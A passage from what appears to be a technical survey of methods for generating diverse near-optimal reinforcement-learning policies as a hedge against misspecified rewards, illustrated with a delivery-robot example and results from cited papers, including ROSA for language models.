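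Suppose two policies each spend half their time at the depot and half on a street the other never uses. With one action in each place, their occupancy measures are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the average is m = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The first policy is at the depot as often as the average, so the depot adds nothing to KL(p ‖ m). It is on its own street twice as often, so that street adds 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. The second policy gives the same result, so the divergence is 0.5 bits.

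The divergence is symmetric. It is 0 when the occupancy measures are identical and 1 when the policies share no state-action pairs. In the second case, the KL divergence between the policies would be infinite, because each visits state-action pairs that the other never visits.

Occupancy measures remove the timing problem, since waiting one step at the start does not change a long-run average. They also record both states and actions. Two robots that circle a block in opposite directions may spend the same share of time on each street, but their actions differ, so the divergence is still large.

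However, the divergence ignores how close together two states are. If a robot's map is made of ten-centimetre squares, a policy that drives the whole route ten centimetres further to the left visits almost none of the same squares as the original. The divergence is then close to 1, although nobody would notice the change. With ten-metre squares, the same shift might not affect the divergence at all.

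Two policies with a small divergence have similar occupancy measures, so they do about equally well on anything the designers left out, and there is little point in offering both. But policies with a large divergence may still be equally bad; for example, two routes through different gardens can have a divergence of 1 and kill the same number of roses.

In *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) compare whole runs instead. They estimate the difference from sample runs, so they don't need to know the transition probabilities. In their example, a clinician can prescribe several small doses of a drug or a single large one, and might choose the large dose if the patient is likely to forget some of the small ones. The stated objective might leave out the patient's memory and rate the two treatments about equally.

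Other methods compare the averages of a few features, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, because a full occupancy measure is too large to handle in a complex environment. These averages can hide differences between policies, since a robot that spends half its time on each side of a street has the same average position as one that stays in the middle. *AutoQD* (2025), a method for finding diverse policies automatically, starts from occupancy measures instead.

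### Ghasemi and colleagues' algorithm

The designers choose the number of policies, k, and a weight, λ. The planner then looks for k occupancy measures that maximise

(1/k) · Σ ⟨ρᵢ, r⟩ + λ · (2/(k(k − 1))) · Σ JSD(ρᵢ ‖ ρⱼ),

where the first sum covers the policies and the second covers every pair of policies. In words, this is the average stated reward plus λ times the average pairwise divergence. The constraints are k copies of those in the ordinary linear program, so they remain linear.

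The objective is harder to handle because it isn't concave. A concave function's value halfway between two points is at least the average of its values at those points, so a search that only moves uphill can't get stuck on a lower peak. If P and Q are different policies, the sets (P, Q) and (Q, P) have the same score. Halfway between these sets, both members are the same even blend of P and Q. The average reward is unchanged but the divergence is zero, so the halfway point has a lower score than either set.

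The objective is convex, so it reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. This means at least one of the best possible sets consists entirely of deterministic policies. But the number of corners can be enormous, and a search that only accepts improvements may stop at a poor one.

Ghasemi and colleagues use the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, which turns the search into a series of ordinary planning problems:

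1. Start with k random policies.
2. For each policy, calculate how quickly the objective would rise if the policy spent slightly more time in each state-action pair. Treat these slopes as a temporary reward function.
3. Solve the ordinary linear program to find the best policy for each temporary reward.
4. Add up how much better these new policies do than the current ones on the temporary rewards. If the total is below a small tolerance, stop.
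5. Otherwise, move the current occupancy measures part of the way towards the new ones, choosing how far by testing the objective at progressively shorter distances. Then return to step 2.

With two policies, the temporary reward for the first policy in pair x is

½ r(x) + (λ/2) · log₂(2ρ₁(x)/(ρ₁(x) + ρ₂(x))).

The second term is a bonus of λ/2 where only the first policy goes, zero where both policies spend equal time, and a penalty where the second policy spends more time. In the depot example, the first policy gets no bonus at the depot, λ/2 on its own street, and an unlimited penalty on the second policy's street. Each policy therefore moves further in the direction it already differs from the other, and the final set can depend heavily on the random start.

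Ghasemi and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a *stationary point*, where the objective does not slope upward in any allowed direction. The proof covers only policies that spend at least a share δ of their time in every state-action pair, because the slopes can become infinite when a share falls to zero. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses a similar restriction and describes it as chopping off the corners of the polytope. The proof therefore excludes deterministic policies, even though the original problem always has a best set made up only of such policies.

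Within the restricted region, the policies at a stationary point may all be the same. If all k policies are identical, every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the temporary rewards are the stated reward divided by k. A set of k copies of the best policy is therefore a stationary point for every λ, and an algorithm that started there would stop immediately. Random starting policies make this unlikely, but they don't ensure that the algorithm ends near the best set.

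The guaranteed speed is also very low. It depends on a constant, λ(1 + δ)/(4δ²), which limits how fast the slopes can change. The grid worlds in the paper's experiments have about 1,800 state-action pairs, so δ can't exceed about 1/1,800. With λ = 8, the constant is at least about 6.5 million. The theorem guarantees almost nothing about the 30 steps the researchers allowed, unless δ is so large that the policies can hardly differ.

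### Choosing λ for the delivery robot

Suppose the planner keeps policy A and needs a second policy to offer with it. The table shows what each pair would score at three values of λ, using an assumed divergence from A for each candidate.

| Second policy | Stated score | Divergence from A | Objective at λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.9 | 0.02 | 9.96 | 9.99 | 10.11 |
| C | 9 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
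| D | 8 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 | 14.5 |

C is the best partner when λ is between about 0.94 and 6. Below that range the planner chooses B, which gives the residents no real alternative, and above it the planner chooses E, which delivers almost nothing. If the planner can also return A twice, as Ghasemi and colleagues' formulation allows, that pair scores 10. It is then the best choice until λ reaches 1, so the planner never selects B.

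It never selects D either, because C has a higher stated score and is further from A. D was the best single policy for limiting regret, but this objective does not reward a policy for being a compromise.

In effect, λ is the amount of average stated reward that the designers would give up for one more bit of average divergence. Its useful range depends on the units of reward, so switching from pounds to pence multiplies the range by 100. A value that worked for one robot is a poor guide for another. It makes sense to try several values and look at the lowest score in each set as well as the average. The set of A and E averages 6.5, which could look acceptable to a designer who didn't notice that E scores only 3.

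### Results in grid worlds

Ghasemi and colleagues tested the algorithm on maps of 19 by 19 squares, divided into rooms with doors between them. The robot earned a large reward for reaching a goal, then went back to the start. It received a large penalty for hitting a wall or an obstacle and a small one for any other step. Whenever it chose to move, it could end up in the wrong neighbouring square.

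The first experiment compared Frank–Wolfe with *projected gradient ascent*, which moves each occupancy measure along the gradient and then finds the nearest valid one. The task was to find two policies in a four-room map with λ = 8. The figures are averages over ten random maps.

| Method | Stated reward per policy | Divergence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | 13.24 | 0.50 | 27 seconds |
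| Projected gradient ascent | −39.02 | 0.34 | 1,489 seconds |

Frank–Wolfe never has to correct an invalid occupancy measure, since any blend of two valid ones is valid. Projected gradient ascent has to make this correction for every policy at every step, and even small errors in it can make the policies much worse. Here, projected gradient ascent had an average objective of −39.02 + 8 × 0.34 = −36.3, compared with 17.2 for Frank–Wolfe. Its score was far below the −4 + 8 × 1 = 4 that two robots would have scored by standing still in different squares.

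The remaining tests of λ and set size used nine-room maps. These had six combinations of doors that led to the goal without going in circles, so the researchers first asked for six policies. At λ = 2, several were nearly identical. As λ increased, the policies became more diverse and their average reward fell, slightly at first and then sharply from around λ = 8. At that point, the best set on some maps consisted of policies that never reached the goal but had very little in common. The delivery robot's switch from C to E at λ = 6 is a smaller example of this change.

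Requesting more policies reduced the average divergence. On one map, requesting four policies at λ = 8 produced four distinct routes, while requesting six produced five clearly distinct policies and one near-copy. Ghasemi and colleagues attribute such near-copies to the map's layout and to the algorithm's tendency to stop at a local maximum.

Averaging over pairs can encourage copies too. Suppose six policies form two groups of three identical ones, and policies from different groups have a divergence of 1. Nine of the 15 pairs contain one policy from each group, so the average divergence is 0.6. Six policies that all differ from one another by 0.55 would score lower, although they offer six choices instead of two. Designers can catch this by checking the divergence between each policy and its nearest neighbour. If asking for one more policy only adds a near-copy, the set is probably large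 enough for that map and value of λ.

Randomness in the environment also affected diversity. When moves in the four-room maps often went wrong, a robot heading for the goal would hit too many obstacles, so the planner returned very different policies with poor rewards. Diversity was lowest when 80% of moves succeeded. It rose again as moves became more reliable, because the robot strayed less from its chosen route.

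These experiments show that the algorithm can find different routes with good stated rewards. They provide no evidence that it improves the true value, because none of them held back a second reward, such as quietness, to test whether someone choosing from the set did better than with the single best policy.

### Setting a minimum score

Designers can set a minimum stated score and choose policies that meet it and differ as much as possible, rather than assigning a weight λ to diversity. For the delivery robot, any minimum above 3 and up to 9 makes C the most different from A of the policies that qualify. A minimum is easier to choose than λ because it is in the same units as the stated score.

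With a minimum stated score, the planner can also find policies that it would not choose at any fixed λ. Suppose a policy F had a stated score of 7 and a divergence of 0.6 from A. F beats C only when λ is above 10, and it beats E only when λ is below 5, so the planner would never choose F with a fixed λ. With a minimum of 7, it would choose F immediately.

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The method trains a second neural network to identify which policy is running from the states it visits. A policy earns a bonus when the network can identify it easily, but only while its own reward is within a tolerance ε of the best known.

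They trained five policies for each of three simulated robots, then added an obstacle, pushed on a joint or disabled some motors. They tried each policy once in the changed setting and kept the best. The diverse set did at least as well as a single ordinary policy in all these tests. It also did at least as well as five policies trained without the diversity bonus, so the gain didn't come just from having five attempts.

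Scores in the original setting were a poor guide to which policy would be most useful later. For one robot, the third of five policies had the lowest score in training, at −133, and the fifth had the highest, at −72. When the researchers applied a strong force to a joint, the third scored best, at −284, while the fifth scored −670 and the other three scored −528 or lower.

In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found that rewarding policies for being easy to identify was sensitive to the starting policies and could lead to poor results. They proposed directly rewarding differences between the policies' average features. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022), each policy must achieve at least a fraction α of the best stated value, and the planner maximises its distance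 from the nearest other policy. This prevents the problem of the two groups of identical policies, which would score zero because each policy's nearest neighbour would be identical to it.

During training, DOMiNO puts more weight on the stated reward when a policy falls below the minimum, and more on diversity when the policy exceeds it (*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, 2024). In a test with a simulated walking figure, ten policies with α = 0.9 included ones that stood on both legs, stood on either leg, or stamped. A fixed weight worked much less smoothly, with results jumping from all diversity and no quality to the opposite.

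The designers can also set a target distance between policies. Policies closer than the target earn a reward for moving apart, and those farther away earn one for moving closer together. This is useful when extremely different policies are likely to be strange rather than helpful.

Setting the threshold for near-optimal policies at a fraction of the best stated value, such as 90%, works only if that value is positive. The best policy in Kumar and colleagues' example scored about −72, and 90% of that is about −65, which the best policy itself doesn't reach. An absolute tolerance is safer when the stated objective consists mostly of penalties.

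DOMiNO's diversity objective still isn't concave, so training may stop at a poor set of policies. The method nevertheless coped well with changes to the robot and its surroundings. Zahavy and colleagues tried ten policies in each changed setting and kept the best. That policy matched one trained only for reward when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large.

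These tests come closer than the grid worlds to measuring whether a varied set is useful. But in both studies, the researchers changed only what the robot could do, and they picked the best policy using the same task reward as in training. They didn't test whether a varied set helps when people want something that the reward leaves out. For example, a set that contains a good way to walk with a broken motor might not contain a quiet way to walk.

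More recent methods keep the minimum value and vary other parts. *Trajectory First* (2025) combines the same minimum value and nearest-neighbour distance. *Dual-Force* (2025) requires its diverse policies to imitate an expert, and learns them from stored data without new trial runs. If the expert was careful about something the designers left out of the objective, the imitation requirement may preserve some of that care, much as a penalty for leaving a trusted policy does.

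Kumar and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep a variety of near-optimal policies. They prove that every deterministic policy within the tolerance is the best policy for some altered version of the problem, which may have different rewards. Adding a forgotten attribute to the reward is one such alteration. However, their argument that a diverse set can cope with all these versions requires the set to contain enough policies, and they don't say how many that is.

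The argument also requires the truly best policy to be near-optimal on the stated objective. This requirement would fail if the residents disliked having a robot on their streets at all. E would then be the best of the five policies, but any minimum score above 3 would remove it from the set before the residents could choose it.

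## Building the set from a range of possible objectives

Of the delivery robot's policies, E differs most from A, but offering it alongside A gains the residents nothing, because A is better for them whether they care about flower beds or noise. Designers who can name some of the objectives that might be true can score a set by how well its best member does under each one, so they don't need a distance measure.

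### The value of the best member

Suppose the residents recognise the best policy for them when they see the set, and pick it. The *expected best-of-set value* is the average true value of that pick:

Σⱼ P(j) · maxᵢ Vⱼ(πᵢ),

where P(j) is the probability that objective j is the true one and Vⱼ(πᵢ) is the value of policy πᵢ under it. The maximum is inside the sum because the residents pick after they know what they care about. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, study this quantity for systems that recommend a few products to a customer. The *worst-case best-of-set value* uses the lowest value over the possible objectives instead of the average.

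| Set | Value if flower beds matter | Value if noise matters | Expected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| A and E | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| A and D | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| C and D | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| A and C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A and C together are worth 3 more than the best single policy, but A and E are worth no more than A and its near-copy B. A difference between policies helps only if it matches something the designers might have left out.

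Combining the best individual policies doesn't work well either. C and D have the highest averages, but as a pair they reach only 7.5. Viappiani and Boutilier give a similar example with four laptops, where half the customers care only about speed and half only about battery life. The two middling laptops have the highest average value, 0.55 each, and offering both raises the average only to 0.6. The fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life average 0.525 each, but offering both gives every customer a value of 1.

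A and C together have a worst case of 9 only if the residents care about just one of the two things. If they might care about both, with weight w on noise and 1 − w on flower beds, A is worth 2 + 7w and C is worth 9 − 6w. At w = 7/13 both are worth 5.77, which is less than D's 6. More generally, by the minimax theorem of game theory, when the possible objectives include every blend of one another, a set can guarantee no more than a single policy that randomises among its members.

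Regret shows the advantage of a set more clearly. Over all these blends, someone who can choose between A and C never loses more than 0.23 compared with the best of the five policies, while someone who has only D can lose 3. Viappiani and Boutilier call the largest such loss *setwise max regret*. Designers planning for the worst case are usually better off using it than the worst-case value.

### How a tolerance limits the hedge

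Many methods that look for different policies accept only those within some tolerance of the best stated score. With a tolerance of 0.5, only A and B qualify, so the best-of-set value cannot exceed 5.5. With a tolerance of 1, C qualifies too and the value rises to 9.

The delivery robot is a favorable case, because sparing the flower beds lowers the stated score by only 1 unit. When omitted attributes compete with the stated ones for resources, every near-optimal policy may do the same harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's ranking example, the highest possible stated score is 14.14. Any state within about 1% of that, scoring at least 14, has so little diversity and well-being that its true value is at most 16, although 20 is possible. A planner could return a thousand different states from this range, and none would be good. Relaxing the tolerance to 10% would raise the best available true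 value to about 18.9, and reaching 20 would take a tolerance of 29%.

To guarantee that the truly best policy is not excluded, the tolerance has to be at least M, the most by which the unstated part of the value can differ between two policies. The best policy's stated score is at most M below the top, because a larger shortfall would outweigh any advantage it had on the unstated part. A small tolerance is therefore safe if the designers have reason to think that nothing they left out matters much.

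A planner with a list of possible objectives does not need a tolerance. Each objective is the stated reward plus a guess at what is missing, so it already penalizes a policy for poor deliveries. E enters the set only if it is the best policy under at least one objective on the list. A tolerance may still help protect against residents who pick badly.

Adding an unlikely objective to the list also does less damage to a set of policies than to a single policy. Including the possibility that the residents dislike the robot altogether switched the worst-case choice from D to E. A set of three can include A, C and E, so the residents lose nothing if that possibility turns out to be false.

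### Choosing members one at a time

The number of possible sets grows very quickly with set size, so planners often build a set *greedily*. They start with the best single policy, then repeatedly add whichever policy raises the expected best-of-set value most.

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that when people always pick the best member, adding a policy never lowers this value, and a policy adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. The second property, *submodularity*, is a form of diminishing returns. By a standard theorem, a greedily chosen set of k policies then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the value of the best set of that size.

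The proof starts from the gap in value between the current set and the best set of k policies. Adding all k policies from the best set would close this gap. Because of diminishing returns, one of them must close at least 1/k of it alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, which is less than 1/e. For two policies, this bound is 1/4, so the greedy set is guaranteed at least 75% of the best value.

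For the delivery robot, C and D tie as the first choice. If the planner starts with C, it adds A and reaches 9, the best value. If it starts with D, adding either A or C gives 7.5, or 83% of the best. D is a good compromise, but it leaves less for a second policy to improve. The same happens with the laptops, where greedy selection starts with a middling one and reaches 0.8 instead of 1.

The guarantee holds only if people pick correctly, since an extra option can otherwise lower the value. It also requires that an empty set be worth zero and that no policy be worth less, and the percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every true value would make no difference to the residents, but the 75% guarantee would then apply to 109 instead of 9, and a set worth −18 on the original scale would satisfy it. Designers can avoid this problem by always including A and counting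 only the gain over A. Here, that also gives the right answer, because C is the best addition to A.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the worst case, where a policy can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. A alone has a worst case of 2, but adding it to C raises the worst case by 6. If a planner starts with D, neither A nor C alone raises the worst case above 6, so a greedy planner has no reason to add either, although adding both would raise it to 9.

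Viappiani and Boutilier also give a way to improve a finished set. For each member, the planner works out what the residents would reveal about their objective by picking it, then replaces it with the best policy given that information. In the set of A and D, picking D would reveal that the residents care about flower beds, so C replaces D. Picking A would reveal that they care about noise, so A stays. The set is now worth 9. When people pick correctly, this step never lowers the expected value, though repeating it can end at a set that is not the best. Viappiani and Boutilier use the same step to prove that the best set of a given size is also the most informative multiple-choice question of that size. A planner that will revise its policies after the residents choose therefore doesn't have to offer worse policies to ask a more informative question.

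### When only the weights are unknown

Sometimes the designers know which attributes matter but not how much. For this case, Nguyen and colleagues score a set of plans with the *Integrated Preference Function*, a measure from operations research. In their application, a person wants a plan to be quick and cheap, and its overall cost is

w · time + (1 − w) · cost,

where the weight w is unknown but has a known probability distribution. The function averages the overall cost of the best plan in the set over all values of w. It is the expected best-of-set value for costs, so lower is better.

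Their example has seven plans. Two are no better than some other plan on either attribute and worse on at least one, which leaves five. Only three of these are ever the best choice:

| Plan | Time | Cost | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| p7 | 12 | 5 | below 2/3 |
| p3 | 7 | 15 | between 2/3 and 10/13 |
| p1 | 4 | 25 | above 10/13 |

If every w is equally likely, offering only p7, the best single plan, gives an average of 8.5. Adding p1 lowers the average to 7.36, and adding p3 as well lowers it only to 7.32. p3 adds little because it is the best choice for only a narrow range of weights, and even there it is only slightly better than the others.

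One way to build such a set is to draw several weights at random and find the best plan for each, but many weights lead to the same plan. In the example, every weight below 2/3 leads to p7, so ten draws could easily return only two different plans. As an alternative, Nguyen and colleagues look for the plan that most improves the current set, but a poor early plan can misdirect the search. Their hybrid method finds the first three plans by drawing weights and the rest by improving the set.

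They tested these methods on 60 problems about air travel, truck deliveries and depots, with up to ten plans per set and ten minutes per problem. With equally likely weights, the hybrid produced a better set than their planner for diverse plans in 57 problems, and random weights did so in 56. So knowing which attributes matter was much more useful than making plans differ in their actions. But the comparison favours the new methods, because they scored the sets using the same attributes and distribution of weights that they had given those methods. The hybrid beat random weights in 37 of the 60 problems, but tended to do worse on the largest ones, where finding the first three plans took most of the time.

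The time needed to compute the function grows roughly exponentially with the number of attributes. The method also assumes that the weights stay the same in all circumstances. A passenger might pay more for a non-stop flight at night than during the day, which a single weight on cost can't represent.

### Adding the best policy for the worst reward

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, do not need a distribution over possible rewards. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the squares of the weights add up to at most one. A policy's average feature totals are enough to score it under any such reward.

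The algorithm starts with the best policy for a random reward. It then repeats two steps:

1. Find the reward under which the best member of the current set does worst. This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve.
2. Find the best policy for that reward. If it does better than every member of the set, add it. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose a robot can spend its time in two places, with one feature for each, and the first policy stays in the first place. The worst reward for this policy gives the first place a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0. The best policy for that reward stays in the second place, so the algorithm adds it to the set. The worst reward must now be bad for both policies, but the limit on the squares prevents both places from having a weight of −1. The lowest weight they can both have is −0.71, so the worst-case value rises from −1 to −0.71.

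Each new policy is the best response to a reward that penalises what the existing policies do, so the policies become different even though the algorithm never measures the distance between them. This depends on the shape of the set of rewards. If each weight could be as low as −1 regardless of the others, the worst reward would always set every weight to −1. Each round would then repeat the same planning problem, and the set of policies would not become more diverse.

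Zahavy and colleagues prove that every addition raises the worst-case value, and that when the algorithm stops, no single further policy would raise it. The stopping rule implies something stronger. At that point no policy at all can beat the set under the current worst reward, so no set of any size has a better worst case. Greedy selection by worst-case value gave no such assurance, as the start from D showed. (In practice, reinforcement learning finds the best policy for each reward only approximately.)

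However, the minimax theorem applies here too, since a ball contains every weighted average of its rewards. A single policy that split its time equally between the two places would also have a worst case of −0.71. If exactly one of the d features is active at each step, no set can have a worst case better than −1/√d. When a set reaches that limit, the worst reward penalizes every feature equally, so all policies are equally bad under it. The guarantee therefore gives little reason to prefer a set to a single policy.

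The experiments give a better reason. In a grid world with several types of item to collect or avoid, Zahavy and colleagues drew 500 random rewards and picked the best policy in the set for each. Their method needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1. Two simpler methods needed more: seven when policies were trained on random rewards, and nine when they were trained on one feature at a time. They also ran the algorithm without a task reward on six simulated bodies, and it found various ways of moving and some poses that resemble yoga.

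These tests had no stated objective, so the sets covered every possible reward, including absurd ones. A delivery robot, for example, doesn't need a policy for a reward that favors losing parcels. The same approach should work if the designers keep the stated reward fixed and vary only the missing part, within a ball whose radius reflects how much that part could matter. With the two known possibilities, a planner that starts with A finds that the worst possibility for A is flower beds. It adds C, the best policy for that case, and then stops because no policy is worth more than 9 in either case.

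When the true reward is known precisely, *generalised policy improvement* can sometimes do better than the best policy in the set. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any member. The result is never worse than the best member and can combine good parts of several. The method needs a numerical reward, though, and residents who only point to the policy they like have not supplied one.

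### Covering a family of welfare functions

Designers may know what each group of people wants but not how to weigh the groups against each other. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider N groups with known rewards and combine their values x₁, …, x_N with a *generalised p-mean*:

((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, worse-off groups count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the Nth root of the product of the values, known as Nash welfare. In the limit p = −∞, only the worst-off group counts.

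Small changes in p can lead to very different policies, and few people know which p they favor. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a *portfolio*. This is a set of policies in which, for every p from −∞ to 1, some member achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. Their algorithm starts at a very low p, finds the best policy there, and searches for a higher p up to which that policy remains good enough. It then finds the best policy at the new p and repeats the search until p reaches 1.

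The portfolio can be small because a fixed policy's welfare never falls as p rises. The best policy at one p therefore remains good enough until the best possible welfare has grown by a factor of 1/α. If all rewards are positive and the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the best welfare can grow by at most a factor of κ in total. The number of policies is therefore at most proportional to

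ln κ / ln(1/α).

For κ = 100, this is about 44 at α = 0.9 and 7 at α = 0.5. It does not depend on the number of groups.

The portfolios were smaller in practice. Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated disaster aid for 12 types of neighbourhood, a simulated taxi serving four routes, and a health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. The programme sends automated voice messages to mothers, and its policy decides who also gets a call from a health worker. The table shows the fraction of the best possible welfare that each portfolio achieved at its worst p. The "fewer problems" column is for a quicker version of the method, which solves only one planning problem per policy.

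| Domain | Policies | Portfolio | Fewer problems | Random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.627 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

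In the disaster setting, increasing the number of random values of p from two to five did not improve the results, perhaps because different values led to similar policies, as random weights did in the planning example. The full method solved 62 planning problems to find five policies for disaster aid and 144 to find ten for the taxi, so the quicker version may be the better choice when planning is slow. In all three domains, the planner chose from policies that the researchers had trained beforehand, so a score of 1.000 means that the portfolio matched the best of those policies. A better policy may exist outside that set.

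The method covers uncertainty about fairness but not about what people want. Suppose half the residents in the delivery robot example care about flower beds and half about noise. D gives each group 6, and no other policy has a higher p-mean for any p up to 1, so D alone is a perfect portfolio. But if all the residents care about the same one of these two things and the designers don't know which, they need both A and C.

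### When the omission is not on the list

All three methods need someone to list what might matter. The list is time and cost for Nguyen and colleagues, the planner's features for Zahavy and colleagues, and each group's reward for Kim and colleagues. Suppose the residents turn out to care about privacy, and the robot's camera does 7 units of harm under A and C but only 1 under D. The set of A and C is then worth only 3, while D is worth 7. The planner left D out because it was not the best policy for anything on the list.

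Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a complete list of attributes. They point to work by Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010) on asking people about both the attributes and their weights, but this approach also depends on people thinking of the right attributes.

The list can help without naming the omitted attribute, as long as it includes an objective that rewards similar behaviour. If the designers list flower beds but the residents are really worried about children who play in the gardens, C is still the right policy. More generally, if the true objective is within ε of a listed one for every state-action pair, a set that contains the best policy for the listed one loses at most 2ε, just as with a single stated objective.

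Designers can use this to cover things they haven't thought of, by listing features that describe behaviour in general. The extreme version has one feature for every state-action pair. Any reward the MDP can express is a weighted sum of these features. Like Regan and Boutilier's questions about situations, they can capture an objection to noise that nobody has listed.

Such a broad list makes the guarantees weak. With about 1,800 state-action pairs, as in Ghasemi and colleagues' grid worlds, the highest worst-case value that Zahavy and colleagues' method can reach is −1/√1800, or about −0.02. The worst reward is then a tiny penalty on everything the robot might do, so we can't tell from it whether the set can avoid a serious harm in one place. Setwise regret avoids this problem but is harder to compute. A small set also can't contain a good policy for each of so many possible rewards.

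A list of intermediate size seems more practical. For a housing estate with 12 streets, the designers could use 48 features, one for each street in each of four parts of the day. They would need to know only that people might object to a robot on a particular street in the early morning, not why. But if the robot has a quiet motor setting and the model doesn't record which setting it uses, quiet and loud trips have identical features, so no choice of weights can make the planner include a quiet one.

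## Training one model to give varied answers when the reward is uncertain

A single policy can also hedge if it chooses at random and people can sample from it more than once. A language model, for example, can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a user who asks three times has three answers to choose from. In MDP terms, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the run ends after that action.

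Standard reinforcement learning tends to remove this variety. If one answer has the highest average reward, the best policy gives it every time, and if several tie, the objective doesn't require the policy to keep using them all. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that variety is the rational response to not knowing the reward. They developed ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions) at Google DeepMind to train a model on a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

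### Crediting the best answer under each reward

Let ρ be the distribution over reward functions. For a prompt x, the model draws n answers y₁, …, yₙ independently. The main version of the method, ROSA+Max, maximises

the average of maxᵢ R(x, yᵢ), over reward functions R drawn from ρ and over the n answers.

This is the expected best-of-set value, except that the members of the set are random draws from one policy.

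In each training step, the program scores all n answers under every reward function. Under each function, an answer's credit is the highest score in the set minus the highest score the set would have without that answer, so only an answer that beats all the others gets credit. The program then averages each answer's credits, weighted by the probabilities of the reward functions, and adjusts the model to make answers with more credit more likely. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the objective.

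Suppose one reward function rewards short correct answers and another rewards long correct ones, and the model samples two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one wrong answer. The long answer gets full credit under the second function because it is the only one that satisfies it. Neither short answer gets credit under the first, because removing one would still leave the other. So the update favours the rarer kind of correct answer in the set.

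Because duplicates get no credit, learning can slow once the model often succeeds. A variant, ROSA+Softmax, replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards the higher scores, so a second success still gets some credit.

### How often to give each answer

For their main theorems, GX-Chen and colleagues assume that each reward function gives 1 to one answer, different for each function, and 0 to all others. With m equally likely functions, the best policy gives each of the m answers with probability 1/m, for any n of at least 2 (Proposition 3.2). The choice of n still affects training, because the objective becomes very flat around its peak when n is much larger than m. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest keeping n below 2m.

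Proposition 4.2 covers unequal probabilities. If function i has probability αᵢ, the best policy gives its answer with probability

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) · αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1)),

where the sum covers the k most likely functions, and k is the largest number for which all k probabilities are positive.

Suppose two functions have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. With two draws, the exponent is −1, so the terms are 1/0.7 = 1.43 and 1/0.3 = 3.33, which sum to 4.76. The more likely answer then gets probability 1 − 1.43/4.76 = 0.7. With three draws, it gets about 0.60.

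| Policy | Likelier answer | Other answer | Chance that at least one draw is right | Chance that a single draw is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier answer | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best for two draws | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Best for three draws | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

With more draws, the likelier answer will probably turn up anyway, so the policy can afford to give the other one more often.

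The policy for two draws matches the 0.7/0.3 probabilities only when there are two functions. With three functions of probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy for two or three draws never gives the third answer. With four draws, it gives that answer about 11% of the time. Designers who want to hedge against an unlikely but serious omission therefore need to use enough draws or score that possibility on a larger scale, which has the same effect as making it more likely.

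### Variety pays when someone selects

The gain from 0.70 to 0.79 requires a person or program to see both answers and recognise the right one. If the first answer is used without this check, the varied policy is right 58% of the time and the repetitive policy 70%.

GX-Chen and colleagues write that their method produces diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". This holds when the reward functions are equally likely, because each of the m answers then has the same average reward and mixing them doesn't lower it. But when two reward functions have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the average reward of a single answer falls by 0.12.

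Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, study the same objective as a way to make agents explore. They point out that without a chance to retry, the rational choice is the action that currently looks best. Uncertainty about the reward is also necessary, because if the reward is fixed and known, always giving the best answer is optimal no matter how many draws there are.

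Independent draws also lose some of the benefit of hedging because they can repeat an answer. In the 0.7/0.3 case, both draws are the same 58% of the time, whereas two separate policies, one for each reward, would always include the right answer. In the delivery robot example, offering A and C together is worth 9. A model that drew twice, choosing A or C with equal probability each time, would average only about 7.4, because half the time the residents would see two copies of one policy.

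### Bonuses for entropy and for diversity

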